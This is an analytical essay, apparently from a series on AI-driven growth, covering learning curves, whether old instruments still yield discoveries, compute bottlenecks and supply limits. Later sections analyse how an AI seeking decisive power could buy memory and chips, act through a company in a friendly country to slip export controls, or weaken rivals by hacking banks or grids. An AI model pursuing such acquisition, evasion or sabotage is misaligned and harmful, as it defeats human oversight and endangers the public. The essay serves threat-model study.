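*Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer, Redner and Trancik, 2011) offers a theory of why some products improve faster than others. It models a product as a set of components, some of which engineers can't change without changing others. Engineers repeatedly pick a component and redesign it along with everything connected to it. The new costs are random, and the engineers keep the redesign only if it lowers the combined cost of those components.

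Suppose every change affects d components, and their cost has already fallen to a fraction y of its starting level. The chance that a random redesign beats the current one is roughly proportional to y^d. When costs have fallen to a tenth, a redesign of a single component is a tenth as likely to succeed as it was at the start, but a redesign of three connected components is only about a thousandth as likely. Each success also saves less, since less cost remains. If m is the number of attempts so far, the cost therefore falls at the rate

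dy/dm = −k · y^(d+1)

where k is a constant. After many attempts, y is proportional to m^(−1/d). This is Wright's law with b equal to 1/d, provided that the number of attempts grows in line with production. The cost halves after every d doublings. If d is 1 the learning rate is 50%, if d is 3 it is 21%, close to Wright's figure for airplanes, and if d is 10 it is 7%. In a real product d varies from part to part, and the part that is hardest to improve eventually sets the pace. The full formula also allows for how hard it is to find better versions of each component.

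The theory explains why simple, self-contained products should improve fastest, but the evidence for it is mostly mathematics and simulation. The theory also can't explain rising costs, because engineers in the model always keep the cheaper version. The American nuclear industry couldn't keep the cheaper version when regulators changed the rules, nor could Lockheed when it lost experienced workers.

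The theory and the case histories suggest that costs fall steeply when factories make a small, standardised product in large numbers. Each copy is a chance to try an improvement, and what works in one factory works in the next. Costs fall slowly or not at all when crews build something large on site, do it rarely and need new approval for each change. Every site is slightly different, the crew may have dispersed since the last project, and regulators may reject a cheaper method.

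Size alone doesn't prevent learning. American shipyards and some other wartime producers cut labour per unit by about 20% with each doubling of production. Wind farms are large too, but factories make most of their parts, and Escobar Rangel and Lévêque cite a study in which the cost of wind capacity fell by more than 10% with each doubling. Whether something counts as small and standardised also depends on which part of it we look at. EDF's operating costs per unit of electricity stayed flat from the mid-1980s, even as its reactors became more expensive to build.

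### Which of these failures could an AI repair?

Forgetting should be the easiest problem to fix, because an AI could keep what it learned in one factory and copy it to every other. In the simplified version of Benkard's model, a company that forgot nothing and built one plane a month would have 120 planes' worth of experience after ten years instead of 25. At a learning rate of 20%, its planes would cost about 40% less. But the AI could remember only what it had measured, so somebody would have to put sensors in the factory before the experienced workers left.

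Tacit knowledge is harder, because an AI has to acquire it before it can copy it. A robot would need to practise on real equipment and spoil some materials. Once it had learned a skill, though, the skill could be copied to every robot of the same kind, whereas each new human technician has to learn it again. The saving would be largest for tasks that many robots perform and smallest for a one-off job like remaking a forgotten material.

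A capable AI could probably avoid some, but not all, of the rise in nuclear construction costs. Much of the indirect cost was for design, purchasing and scheduling, which the AI could do. If a plant's cost had doubled and the AI had prevented the 72% of the increase that came from indirect costs, the plant would have cost only 28% more. This is an upper bound on the saving from indirect costs, since some of this work existed to satisfy inspectors or cope with new rules. Eash-Gates and colleagues also estimated that automation and better site management could cut the cost of the containment building by 34% from its 2017 level. The building would still be 30% more expensive than in 1976, mainly because the newer design uses more steel and concrete.

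An AI can't stop regulators from changing the rules, and if it or its owner ignored the rules to build faster, a government could shut the site down.

These limits matter for estimates of how fast an automated economy could grow. Robots have the traits that predict a steep fall in cost, so the learning curve that Forethought expects for them is plausible, though its speed is uncertain. Construction mostly lacks those traits, and its share of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy would have to be about four times today's. The amount of material that American construction crews installed per hour fell by about 14% over the decades that Eash-Gates and colleagues studied. Factories and warehouses are much simpler than reactors, as Tesla's 168-day project in Shanghai suggests, and robots could build the same design hundreds of times. Even so, the robots would probably get cheaper much faster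 than the buildings and power stations they need.

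## Whether old instruments still yield new discoveries

Cheap robots could run far more experiments than people do now, but an AI controlling them would learn something new only if their equipment could still reveal it. People who think existing equipment is enough expect that a better mind could still discover plenty with ordinary instruments, while those who think new capabilities require new machines expect ordinary instruments to have little left to reveal. Several researchers have studied this by counting past discoveries and checking how old the equipment was.

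### Forty-three discoveries about the sky

Martin Harwit, an astronomer then at Cornell University, made the best-known count of astronomical discoveries for his book *Cosmic Discovery* (1981, republished 2019). He listed 43 kinds of object or event in the sky, from stars, which people have always known about, to gamma-ray bursts, which astronomers reported in 1973. His *Physicists and astronomy*, also from 1981, summarises the results.

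Of the discoveries made between 1954 and 1979, by far the largest share came within five years of the technique they needed becoming available. None came from an instrument more than 25 years old. Harwit concluded that a new instrument soon stops revealing new kinds of things, and that finding more usually takes an instrument many times more sensitive or precise. But by his dating, only 14 of the 43 discoveries were made in those 25 years, so the sample is small.

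Radio astronomers made a new discovery largely with existing telescopes by combining them. Telescopes that could measure angles of about one arcsecond were good enough to pick out the first quasars, which are extremely bright and distant objects. Some quasars contain parts that seem to fly apart faster than light, but seeing this took measurements a thousand times finer. A thousand more of the older telescopes, each working alone, would have missed it. Astronomers got the finer measurements by recording signals at existing telescopes thousands of kilometres apart, timing them with atomic clocks and combining the recordings.

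Harwit also found that many discoverers used equipment that armed forces had already paid for. Radio astronomy grew quickly after the Second World War because of wartime radar, and the satellites that found gamma-ray bursts were built to detect secret nuclear tests.

One of his cases supports the opposite view. In 1965 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson of Bell Laboratories reported a faint microwave signal from every direction, which turned out to be left over from the Big Bang. George Gamow and two colleagues had predicted such radiation more than a decade earlier, but Penzias and Wilson hadn't heard of the prediction. In 1961 an engineer at Bell Laboratories had measured about two degrees more noise in a horn antenna than he could explain. Somebody who knew of both the prediction and the noise could have suspected the answer then. But the unexplained noise was no larger than the likely error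 in the measurement, so confirming the suspicion would still have taken careful work.

The equipment for major discoveries has also tended to grow. *Big and Small* (2010) compares ten astronomical discoveries that won Nobel Prizes and finds that large facilities became more important over time. Victor Hess discovered cosmic rays from a balloon in 1912, while the 2006 prize went to scientists who had used a satellite. The size ratings are subjective and there are only ten cases, so this is weak evidence of a trend.

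### Krauss's larger count

Alexander Krauss has extended the argument to all of science. *Discovery tools* (Krauss 2026) examines the 533 discoveries that won Nobel Prizes from 1901 to 2022, 149 of which were themselves new methods or tools. A related study covers 761 discoveries, including important ones that won no prize. *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods* (Krauss 2025) traces more than 350 scientific fields to the methods that opened them.

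The website AcademicJobs summarises the study of 761 discoveries. In 25% of the Nobel cases the discoverer had invented the tool, in 47% the discoverer had adopted someone else's, and in the other 28% the tool was the discovery. In the nineteenth century, discoveries came on average about 30 years after the tools that made them possible. Since 1975, 51% of discoveries have come within four years of the tool.

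Krauss thinks this explains much of what looks like luck. In *Predictable serendipity* (2026) he finds that about one in six major discoveries involved a reported lucky moment, but that these moments usually came soon after someone created a powerful new tool. Other researchers with the same tool could have made the same discoveries.

These findings are weaker evidence for the need for new machines than they seem. Krauss counts a discovery as relying on a new tool if it applied a recently developed tool to that problem for the first time. A biologist who borrows a physicist's instrument can therefore count as using a new tool, and an AI could do the same by ordering the instrument. If 51% of recent discoveries came within four years of the tool, the other 49% took longer, and tools more than four years old are often on sale.

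New tools can also be cheap. Krauss estimated what it cost to develop the ten methods and tools that led to the most Nobel-winning discoveries. Six cost less than $1,000 in 2025 prices, and the other four cost between $1,000 and $10,000. The first working particle accelerator, in 1929, cost Ernest Lawrence about $467 in today's money, and the first electron microscope cost about $2,800. These figures seem to cover mainly the materials for a first version, not salaries or the laboratory. Lawrence's later accelerators cost 100 times as much as his first.

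An AI with an ordinary workshop might build new instruments from parts anyone can buy, and its costs might stay low until it needed a large version. A review in *Nature* of Krauss's book *The Engine of Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that AI systems are most useful as designers of new scientific tools.

### What counting successes can't show

Harwit and Krauss started with discoveries and looked back at the tools, so their data can't show how often a new tool leads to a discovery. Suppose that laboratories made 50 discoveries, 40 of them with recent instruments. If only 100 of 1,000 laboratories had recent instruments, those laboratories made discoveries at 36 times the rate of the others. If 800 had them, the rates were identical. Abler or better-funded researchers may also get new instruments first, which would make the instruments seem more productive than they are.

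A discovery also can't happen before the last tool it needs exists, so any history of science will show discoveries following tools. The short gaps both authors found are better evidence, because they suggest that researchers quickly find what a new instrument makes easy to see. But people sometimes build an instrument to find something they already expect. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists later designed the LIGO detectors to measure changes in distance of a ten-thousandth of the width of a proton. LIGO first detected the waves in 2015.

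Astronomers had indirect evidence for gravitational waves from an older instrument decades before LIGO detected them. In 1974 Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor used the Arecibo radio telescope, then about ten years old, to find a pair of very dense stars circling each other. By 1978 Taylor's group had shown that the orbit was shrinking at about the rate Einstein's theory predicts if the stars are losing energy as gravitational waves. This was enough to conclude that the waves exist, but astronomers could not have used Arecibo to observe two black holes colliding, as they later did with LIGO.

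Theory has sometimes led the way too. In a 2012 essay, the physicist Freeman Dyson contrasts the historian Peter Galison's tool-dominated account of physics with the years from 1900 to 1930, when Einstein, Heisenberg and others made progress through abstract ideas. Krauss (2024), in *Redefining the scientific method*, found that 23% of major discoveries since 1900 involved no experiment, including observational work such as astronomy. Only 6% involved no observation, which is a better guide to how often thinking was enough, though even those theorists could draw on other people's measurements.

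### Skill or resources in biology?

Amodei argues that intelligence matters much more in biology than this record suggests. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he estimates that roughly one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress, and that with many more talented researchers such discoveries could come at least ten times as often. He notes that a small number of people make them, often repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. He adds that many could have come years earlier, and that the successful projects were often small ones that few people had thought promising.

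Repeated success by the same researchers is evidence against pure luck. If 10,000 equally able researchers made 100 discoveries at random, the chance that any of them made more than one would be only about 40%. But success also brings money, students and early access to equipment, which would produce the same pattern. Krauss found that most inventors of the ten leading tools were fairly unknown and hadn't made a major discovery before.

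Amodei's example of a late discovery is CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses that biologists have turned into a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. Japanese researchers noticed its repeated sequences in 1987, but 25 years passed before anyone showed how to reprogram it. Early researchers lacked data as well as insight. The Spanish microbiologist Francisco Mojica worked out where the short stretches of DNA between the repeats came from by searching public databases for matches. Of about 4,500 stretches, only 88 resembled any known sequence, and about two-thirds of those matched viruses or similar genetic parasites. In 1987 the databases held so few viral sequences that the same search would probably have found nothing.

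Mojica published his result in 2005. Scientists at Danisco, a maker of yogurt cultures, confirmed the defence experimentally in 2007. In 2012 Emmanuelle Charpentier, Jennifer Doudna and their colleagues reprogrammed the defence in a test tube, using routine biochemical methods. An AI working in 2005 might have saved most of the seven years to 2012. It could have saved much less of the 18 years before 2005, because it would have had to wait for other people to sequence more viruses or pay to sequence them itself.

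Amodei's remark about small projects has the same problem as the counts of new tools, because nobody lists the small projects that failed. If 10,000 small projects each had a one in 1,000 chance of success, they would produce about ten discoveries, while 20 large projects with a one in ten chance each would produce about two. Most discoveries would then come from small projects, even though each large project was 100 times as likely to succeed.

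### Cheap tools and published results

Graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, is the standard example of a discovery that seems to have needed almost no equipment. In 2004 Andre Geim, Konstantin Novoselov and colleagues in Manchester described making it by peeling layers off graphite with adhesive tape. Such tape had been on sale since 1930, and physicists had calculated graphene's properties in 1947.

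Finding the sheets was harder than making them. The team pressed the flakes onto silicon coated with 300 nm of oxide, which makes a single layer just visible under an ordinary microscope. If the coating is 5% thicker, the layer can become invisible. They confirmed the layer's thickness with an atomic force microscope, which dates from the mid-1980s, and attached tiny electrical contacts using methods from the chip industry. A well-equipped university had access to all of this equipment, so graphene is good evidence for established capacity. But most of the equipment didn't exist in 1947, so the discovery came perhaps 15 years after it became possible, rather than 57.

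Some discoveries need no equipment because the evidence is already in print. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, noticed two groups of medical articles that didn't cite each other. One reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold, tend to have unusually thick blood, and the other that fish oil makes blood thinner. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment. In 1989 a trial with 32 patients found that it helped those who had Raynaud's syndrome on its own, but not those whose syndrome was caused by another disease.

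Swanson's method can generate far more ideas than anyone can test. If articles linked a disease to 50 changes in the body, and each change to 200 substances, there would be up to 10,000 substances to consider. An AI that had read everything could rank them better than a person, but the trials would still take time. Some ideas would fail because the original articles were wrong.

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on a much larger set of published measurements, about 170,000 protein structures from the Protein Data Bank, an archive that began with seven structures in 1971. The archive's American managers estimate that replacing a structure would cost about $100,000 on average, so replacing the training data would cost around $17 billion. Training took the equivalent of 100 to 200 ordinary AI chips for a few weeks. AlphaFold is strong evidence that old data can still yield new discoveries, and an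 AI could repeat this cheaply wherever such an archive exists.

### The same measurement a million times

Both sides pay little attention to the possibility that repeating an old measurement often enough can amount to a new experiment. Researchers who study the genetics of height, for example, use genotyping arrays to check positions in people's DNA and compare the results with their heights, measured with a tape measure. The table gives results from the international GIANT consortium and its collaborators.

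| Year | People studied | Genetic variants linked to height |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 184,000 | 180 |
| 2014 | 253,000 | 697 |
| 2018 | about 700,000 | 3,290 |
| 2022 | 5.4 million | 12,111 |

The measurement hardly changed, but larger studies can detect smaller effects. Because researchers test around a million independent positions, they accept a link only if chance would produce one as strong less than once in 20 million tests. If a variant explains a share q of the differences in height, the number of people needed for an 80% chance of detecting it is about

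n = 40 / q

Detecting a variant that explains 0.1% of the differences takes about 40,000 people, and detecting one that explains 0.001% takes 4 million. No analysis could reliably find the second kind in a study of 40,000 people, because its effect would be too small to distinguish from random variation.

Repeating an experiment also helps find rare events. A laboratory that runs 1,000 trials will almost certainly miss something that happens once in a million trials. One that runs a million has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once, and one that runs three million has a 95% chance. Astronomers have made similar gains by recording more of the sky. *Astronomy* magazine (2005) described the enormous volume of data from projects such as the Sloan Digital Sky Survey as a possible new tool of discovery.

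Repeating measurements many times is the most promising use of cheap equipment for an AI, because sequencing and similar measurements now cost much less. Repetition reduces random errors but not systematic ones. For example, most people in the 2022 height study had European ancestry, and its results predicted height much less well in other groups. Repetition also cannot extend an instrument's range, which was the difficulty in Amodei's accelerator example.

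### AI systems in ordinary laboratories

In 2025 and 2026 several groups let AI systems plan experiments on standard equipment. One of the largest trials connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to the automated laboratory of the American biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to improve *cell-free protein synthesis*, in which the contents of broken-open cells make a protein in a tube. GPT-5 proposed the mixtures, robots made and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next round. In February 2026 the companies reported that, after more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds, they had cut the cost of making a standard fluorescent protein to $422 per gram, from a previous best of $698.

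The system chose from a very large number of possible experiments. Ten ingredients at five concentrations each, for example, would give almost ten million mixtures, and 36,000 would be less than 0.4% of them. The trial therefore shows that an AI can improve on the best published work using equipment that anyone can hire. But the AI improved a known process for one protein, people still prepared materials and supervised the robots, and both companies sell the kind of service they were testing. We learn little from the trial about whether an AI could find something nobody was looking for.

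Other reports describe larger improvements. In December 2025 OpenAI and the start-up Red Queen Bio said that GPT-5 had made a standard method for copying DNA into bacteria 79 times as efficient, partly by suggesting two extra proteins. In Times Higher Education's *Could an AI ever win a Nobel prize?*, the chemist Omar Yaghi says that after three rounds of experiments suggested by AI, his laboratory made a material more crystalline than any reported before. He describes this as two weeks of progress instead of ten years, but the ten years are his own guess, and he may have chosen his most striking example.

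An AI's contribution is also hard to judge when people already knew part of the answer. In February 2025 Google gave its AI co-scientist a question that José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years studying, about how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. In two days it suggested the explanation the team had reached but not yet published. Critics noticed that one of the team's earlier papers, which the system had seen, contained an important part of the answer. Connecting published facts is still useful, as Swanson showed, but people had done the years of experiments that produced those facts.

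The same question arose in September 2026, when Anthropic said that its model Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). According to The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, a research group in Copenhagen objected that it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, the case is better evidence that an AI can build on unpublished laboratory work than that it can replace such work. But two laboratories can find the same thing independently, so the earlier study doesn't by itself show that Claude's contribution was small.

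### Does AI research need the largest computers?

The computer is the expensive instrument in AI research. Some people expect a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their own algorithms faster and faster without new hardware. If this happened, an AI with a fixed supply of chips could pull far ahead of its rivals. The main objection is that researchers learn what works by training models, which takes computing power.

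Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, quantifies this objection, which is the ceiling problem with computing in place of experiments. Economists have estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between workers and machines in American manufacturing. If that figure held for AI research, unlimited thinking could speed up progress only about sixfold. Davidson thinks the elasticity for AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1. At 0.83, the maximum speedup would be about 32-fold.

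He gives several reasons for expecting a higher figure than in manufacturing. The factory estimates come from places where the ratio of workers to machines varied about twofold, while an AI might increase the amount of thinking many thousands of times. Those estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey he cites of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be about six times as fast if everyone in their field were as good as the best employee. Better algorithms also let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. If a new algorithm halves the computing needed to train a model of a given ability, the laboratory can run twice as many such experiments.

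Sceptics reply that the experiments that matter are those close in size to the largest models, and these get bigger as the models do. Davidson answers that such experiments have become much rarer over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow. This is a good argument against the idea that progress strictly depends on the number of near-frontier experiments. It is a weaker argument against the idea that progress partly depends on it, since the number of researchers also grew enormously and may have made up for the loss.

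Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity directly, using estimates of spending, staff and wages at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to wages. If the price of computing halved, a company with an elasticity of 0 would use the same amount of computing per researcher and spend half as much on it. With an elasticity of 2.58, it would use six times as much per researcher and spend three times as much.

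Whitfill and Wu's estimate was 2.58 when they counted computing power as the input, so thinking could easily replace it. When they counted near-frontier experiments instead, the estimate was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the margin of error includes zero, which would mean that thinking can't replace such experiments at all. They prefer the second version and conclude that computing power could seriously limit an intelligence explosion.

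Their data can hardly settle the question. The companies don't publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu relied on one report about OpenAI's spending in 2024 and assumed that research computing was a constant multiple of training computing. That assumption nearly fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance. As one reader pointed out, the method also assumes that companies balance their spending on staff and computing efficiently, which is doubtful in an industry that was growing so fast.

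A commenter on Davidson's post raised a problem with the formula. Computing available for AI experiments grew about a hundred-million-fold in 13 years, while the number of frontier researchers grew perhaps a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold. If neither could replace the other, researchers should now be the scarce input, and adding AI researchers would speed up progress enormously before computing became the limit again. A low elasticity of substitution therefore doesn't guarantee a low ceiling on the speedup, because the ceiling also depends on which input is scarce today.

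Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that algorithms could improve enough within a year to match the effect of using 100,000 times as much training compute, without any new hardware. He calls the numbers very tentative. He expects computing limits to matter little in the early stages and more after several tenfold improvements.

Language models offer examples for both sides. In 2017 Google researchers trained the first Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, on a single machine with eight chips. The largest version took three and a half days. In 2020 OpenAI researchers used small models to work out how best to use more computing power, and concluded that most of it should go into bigger models rather than more training text. Companies followed roughly that advice for two years. In 2022 DeepMind trained more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters and found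 that the amount of text should grow just as fast as the model. It then tested this on a 70-billion-parameter model, which outperformed an earlier DeepMind model four times its size trained with the same amount of computing.

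## Whether cheap capacity can be bought in quantity

GPT-5 improved a laboratory process by testing 36,000 mixtures in a facility that was already running. An AI trying to gain decisive power would need far more equipment than one laboratory has. The price of one unit is a poor guide to the price of a million or to how long delivery would take, and some sellers might refuse to supply them.

### What a large order does to the price

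Most factories and power stations already have customers. A buyer who wants a thousandth of their output can get it at close to the market price, but one who wants a tenth has to bid until other customers give up that much. Suppose factories can't produce more in the short run, and other customers buy about 0.2% less for each 1% rise in price. If a newcomer takes a share s of the total, the price rises by a factor of

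(1 − s)^(−1/0.2) = (1 − s)^(−5)

If the price elasticity of demand is 0.2, buying a thousandth of the capacity raises the price by 0.5%, buying a tenth raises it by 69%, and buying 30% raises it sixfold. The 0.2 is only an illustration. Where customers can easily switch to something else, the price rises less.

The market for memory chips in 2026 came close to this example. In the third quarter, customers paid the world's DRAM makers nearly $200 billion, 4.7 times as much as a year earlier, for only about 4% more memory, according to Counterpoint figures in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The 4% slightly understates the growth in production, because the stacked memory that AI processors use takes up more of each wafer than the same amount of ordinary memory. *Parasını verseler de alamayacaklar*, in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, reports that the contract price of one common chip rose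 from about $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026.

Older memory also got more expensive, although companies have known how to make it for years. In July, Han (2026) reported in *Enterprise SSD shortage lifts DDR4 8Gb 3Q26 contract prices* that prices were rising for DDR4, the previous generation. Revenue at three Taiwanese companies that mainly make older kinds of memory rose 49% to 74% from the second quarter to the third, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce in UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*. Reproduction cost can therefore rise steeply for a while when demand grows faster than manufacturers can add capacity.

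Long-term contracts make it even harder for a newcomer to buy a lot of memory cheaply. TrendForce says that price caps in such contracts now cover nearly half of all DRAM purchases. If the customers with contracts keep their share, a newcomer who wants a tenth of the world's memory has to buy a fifth of what remains. In the example above, the price would then triple instead of rising by 69%. An AI that controlled a company with such a contract would be much better placed than one that had to start buying without one.

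Forecasts of supply differ. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% over two to three quarters. TrendForce expected shipments to keep growing in the last quarter of 2026. Both could be right if the makers are sending more to cloud companies and less to everyone else. The head of TeamGroup, a Taiwanese memory module maker, told investors in November that some customers might not find memory even if they were willing to pay, and that supply would not match demand before the second half of 2028. His company profits from high prices, so he may be exaggerating.

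One expensive input can absorb a lot of extra spending. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that the big cloud companies will invest 50% more in 2027 than in 2026, and that memory's share of the total will rise from 47% to 68%. For every $100 they invested in 2026, they would invest $150 in 2027, and spending on memory would rise from $47 to $102. Spending on everything else, including processors and buildings, would fall from $53 to $48.

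### Electricity and older chip factories

Electricity prices have also jumped where demand has grown faster than supply. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 American states, holds auctions in which power companies promise to have capacity available. The price per megawatt per day was about $29 for the year that began in June 2024, about $270 for the next year and about $329, the most the rules allowed, for the year that began in June 2026. Data centres were only one cause, along with the closure of old plants and a change in how PJM counts capacity. New and upgraded plants supplied only about 2% of the capacity bought in the last of these auctions, so the elevenfold rise in price had added little capacity by then.

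The shortage of mature-node chips has been much milder. UDN's *產能排擠、大廠減產加劇 晶圓代工成熟製程漲價效應延至2027年* reports TrendForce's estimate that the ten largest contract manufacturers would use 88% of their capacity for 8-inch (200-millimetre) wafers in 2026, and that prices had risen by 5% to 15%. These factories had spare capacity when demand picked up, while memory makers had little. Still, Chen (2026), in *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity*, reported in July that some chip designers couldn't get enough supply to fill their orders.

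Some of this capacity is disappearing. TSMC and Samsung are both cutting 8-inch production, and TSMC, which said in 2019 that it had never closed a fab, has begun to cut older 12-inch production too. Large manufacturers are moving resources to advanced chips and packaging, which earn more. TechNode's *TSMC to raise mature-node foundry prices starting January 2027* (2026) reports that TSMC has told several customers to expect higher prices. UDN's *成熟製程需求爆發、台積訂單外溢效應 聯電、力積電醞釀大漲價* reports that UMC expected to use more than 90% of its capacity, and repeats a rumour that another Taiwanese company, PSMC, might raise some prices by 40%.

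*AI power chip boom revives 8-inch fabs* (Jo, 2026) reports that two other manufacturers, South Korea's SK Keyfoundry and DB HiTek, are adding 8-inch capacity to meet demand for chips that manage power in data centres. Some customers have also moved their orders to Chinese factories. These reports don't give a worldwide total, but they show that owners will shut down old capacity that still works if something else is more profitable. An AI could therefore find less established equipment to buy than a list of today's factories suggests.

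### How long building takes

A buyer who can't get enough existing capacity can pay someone to build more. In an economy that doubles every 1.2 years, as in Binder's estimate with construction delays, builders have to start long before anyone needs the result. If a project takes L years, the capacity under construction has to equal

2^(L/1.2) − 1

times the capacity already running. The table applies this to some real projects.

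| Project | Years from start to use | Capacity under construction for each unit running |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's Shanghai factory | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Most factories | 1 to 2 | 0.8 to 2.2 |
| TSMC's first fab in Japan (mature and 12/16 nm chips) | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| TSMC's first fab in Arizona (4 nm chips) | about 3.5 | 6.6 |
| A reactor in China | 5 to 6 | 17 to 31 |

The times for the two fabs run from the start of construction to volume production, so they include installing and adjusting the machines. Power projects also have to wait for a connection to the grid. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American projects completed in 2023 had typically taken almost five years to go from asking for a connection to producing electricity, compared with less than two in 2008. An AI can't shorten that wait by designing a better power station, although it could build one next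 to its factory.

Long construction times slow Binder's economy less than the table suggests, because only some projects take that long. *The AI Industrial Explosion* includes a case in which new buildings come into use after an average of two years, equivalent to about four years of construction. With plants running around the clock, the economy would double in about 1.4 years, compared with 0.9 without delays.

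Growth starts more slowly. In the model of the changeover from today's economy, if people save half their income and the average delay for all new capital is one year instead of half a year, electricity output doubles after 5.8 years instead of 4.3 and quadruples after 8.4 years.

One reader of the series thought that doubling production of the newest chips every year might be the main obstacle, because it would mean expanding a very complex industry with long waits for equipment. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, so such an economy could make up for long waits by ordering more. He added that his industry categories might be too broad to reveal the problem. Another commenter suggested that EUV lithography would be hard to expand quickly but that production of older chips would not.

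The memory shortage supports the first reader, at least for the first year or two, because much higher spending brought little extra memory and TrendForce expects little more before 2028. The shortage is weaker evidence about the long run, because high profits give memory makers a strong reason to build factories, which will eventually open. They may also have held back because they lost money after earlier booms. An AI planning for its own use wouldn't have that worry, but it would have to persuade the makers or build the factories itself.

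Building quickly also costs more. Forethought points out that a company normally spreads the cost of a factory over many years of production. If production has to cover the cost of a copy of the factory within one year, the building cost per robot is ten times what it would be if spread over ten years. This is one reason Forethought lengthened its first estimate of how long robots would take to pay for themselves.

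### Tasks that resist automation

People could also be the scarce input. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat the economy as a set of tasks that all have to happen, some of which machines may never do. They call the scarcest tasks *weak links*. Suppose that AI and machines take over all but a share s of the tasks and can do them without limit, while people produce as much as before in the remaining ones. Output then rises by a factor of

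(1/s)^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which makes it hard for more of one task to compensate for less of another. If machines did a third of all work by value for nothing, roughly everything people now do at a computer, output would rise by less than a fifth. If only 5% of tasks were left to people, output would rise by a factor of 3.6, and would then grow only as fast as people got better at those tasks.

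This seems to contradict Binder's reply that production could still grow twentyfold with one task in twenty left to people, but the two figures answer different questions. The factor of 3.6 assumes that nobody moves into the remaining tasks. Binder moves everybody into them, so each has 20 times as many workers as before, and he assumes that more of one task can't compensate for less of another at all (σ = 0). If M is the number of times more workers each remaining task has, the two effects multiply:

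M · (1/s)^(σ/(1−σ))

The table shows the result for s = 5%, assuming that people initially did all the tasks and were spread evenly across them.

| Displaced workers who can do a remaining task | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3.6 | 20 |
| One in ten | 2.9 | 10 | 58 |
| All | 20 | 72 | 400 |

Binder's arithmetic is therefore right, and even cautious about how easily one task can substitute for another, but its result depends heavily on the first column. A former lorry driver can learn to carry boxes within days. If the remaining task is adjusting a lithography machine, very few displaced workers could do it within a year, and production might grow threefold instead of twentyfold. Twentyfold growth is only about 4.3 doublings, which would take a little over five years at 1.2 years each. Binder expects machines to have taken over the last tasks by then.

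Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that may need people for decades include helping a patient with dementia, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport. Such work matters for income as economists measure it but isn't needed to make steel. Binder forecasts only physical production, so these tasks would not slow the economy he forecasts, though another of their examples, rewiring an old building, would. The two forecasts are therefore partly about different things, and a country's arms industry could grow rapidly while its total income grew modestly.

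In Jones and Tonetti's full model, workers do move between tasks, and growth is slow mainly because automation is slow. When they assume that machines keep improving as they have across American business, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be under constant growth. When they assume that all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects automation to come sooner and growth to reach at least 30% a year by then. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks, though the timing of automation seems at least as important.

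Weak links could also help an attacker. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that they slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because damaging a single link can do great harm. If an economy needed ten inputs in fixed proportions, doubling nine of them would add nothing, while halving one would halve its output. An AI that couldn't out-produce its rivals might still weaken them by hacking their banks or electricity grids. It would also have to protect its own weak links, including the people it still needed.

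### Sellers and governments that refuse

A buyer with enough money still can't buy equipment if nobody will supply it. The rules on established equipment differ a lot between products, and governments have changed them often.

Many of the largest DNA manufacturers voluntarily compare orders with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. In 2024 the White House issued a framework under which federally funded researchers would have to buy from companies that do this. In May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise or replace it. Britain published its own voluntary guidance in 2024. Whether an order is checked therefore depends partly on which company the customer chooses and who pays for the order.

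Cloud companies must refuse customers who are under sanctions, but ordinary customers face few checks. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large AI models that could be used for harm. In January 2025 it issued a broader rule limiting how much advanced computing power most countries could buy, but announced in May that it would withdraw the rule.

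The controls on chip-making equipment are stricter, but they mostly target China and the newer processes. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to supply equipment to Chinese factories that make advanced chips, which for processors means roughly 16 nm and below. The Netherlands has required export licences for the better DUV machines since 2023. Chinese factories making older chips can still buy most of their equipment, unless they are on a blacklist. Companies in friendly countries face far fewer limits, so the controls would do little to stop an AI that acted through one.

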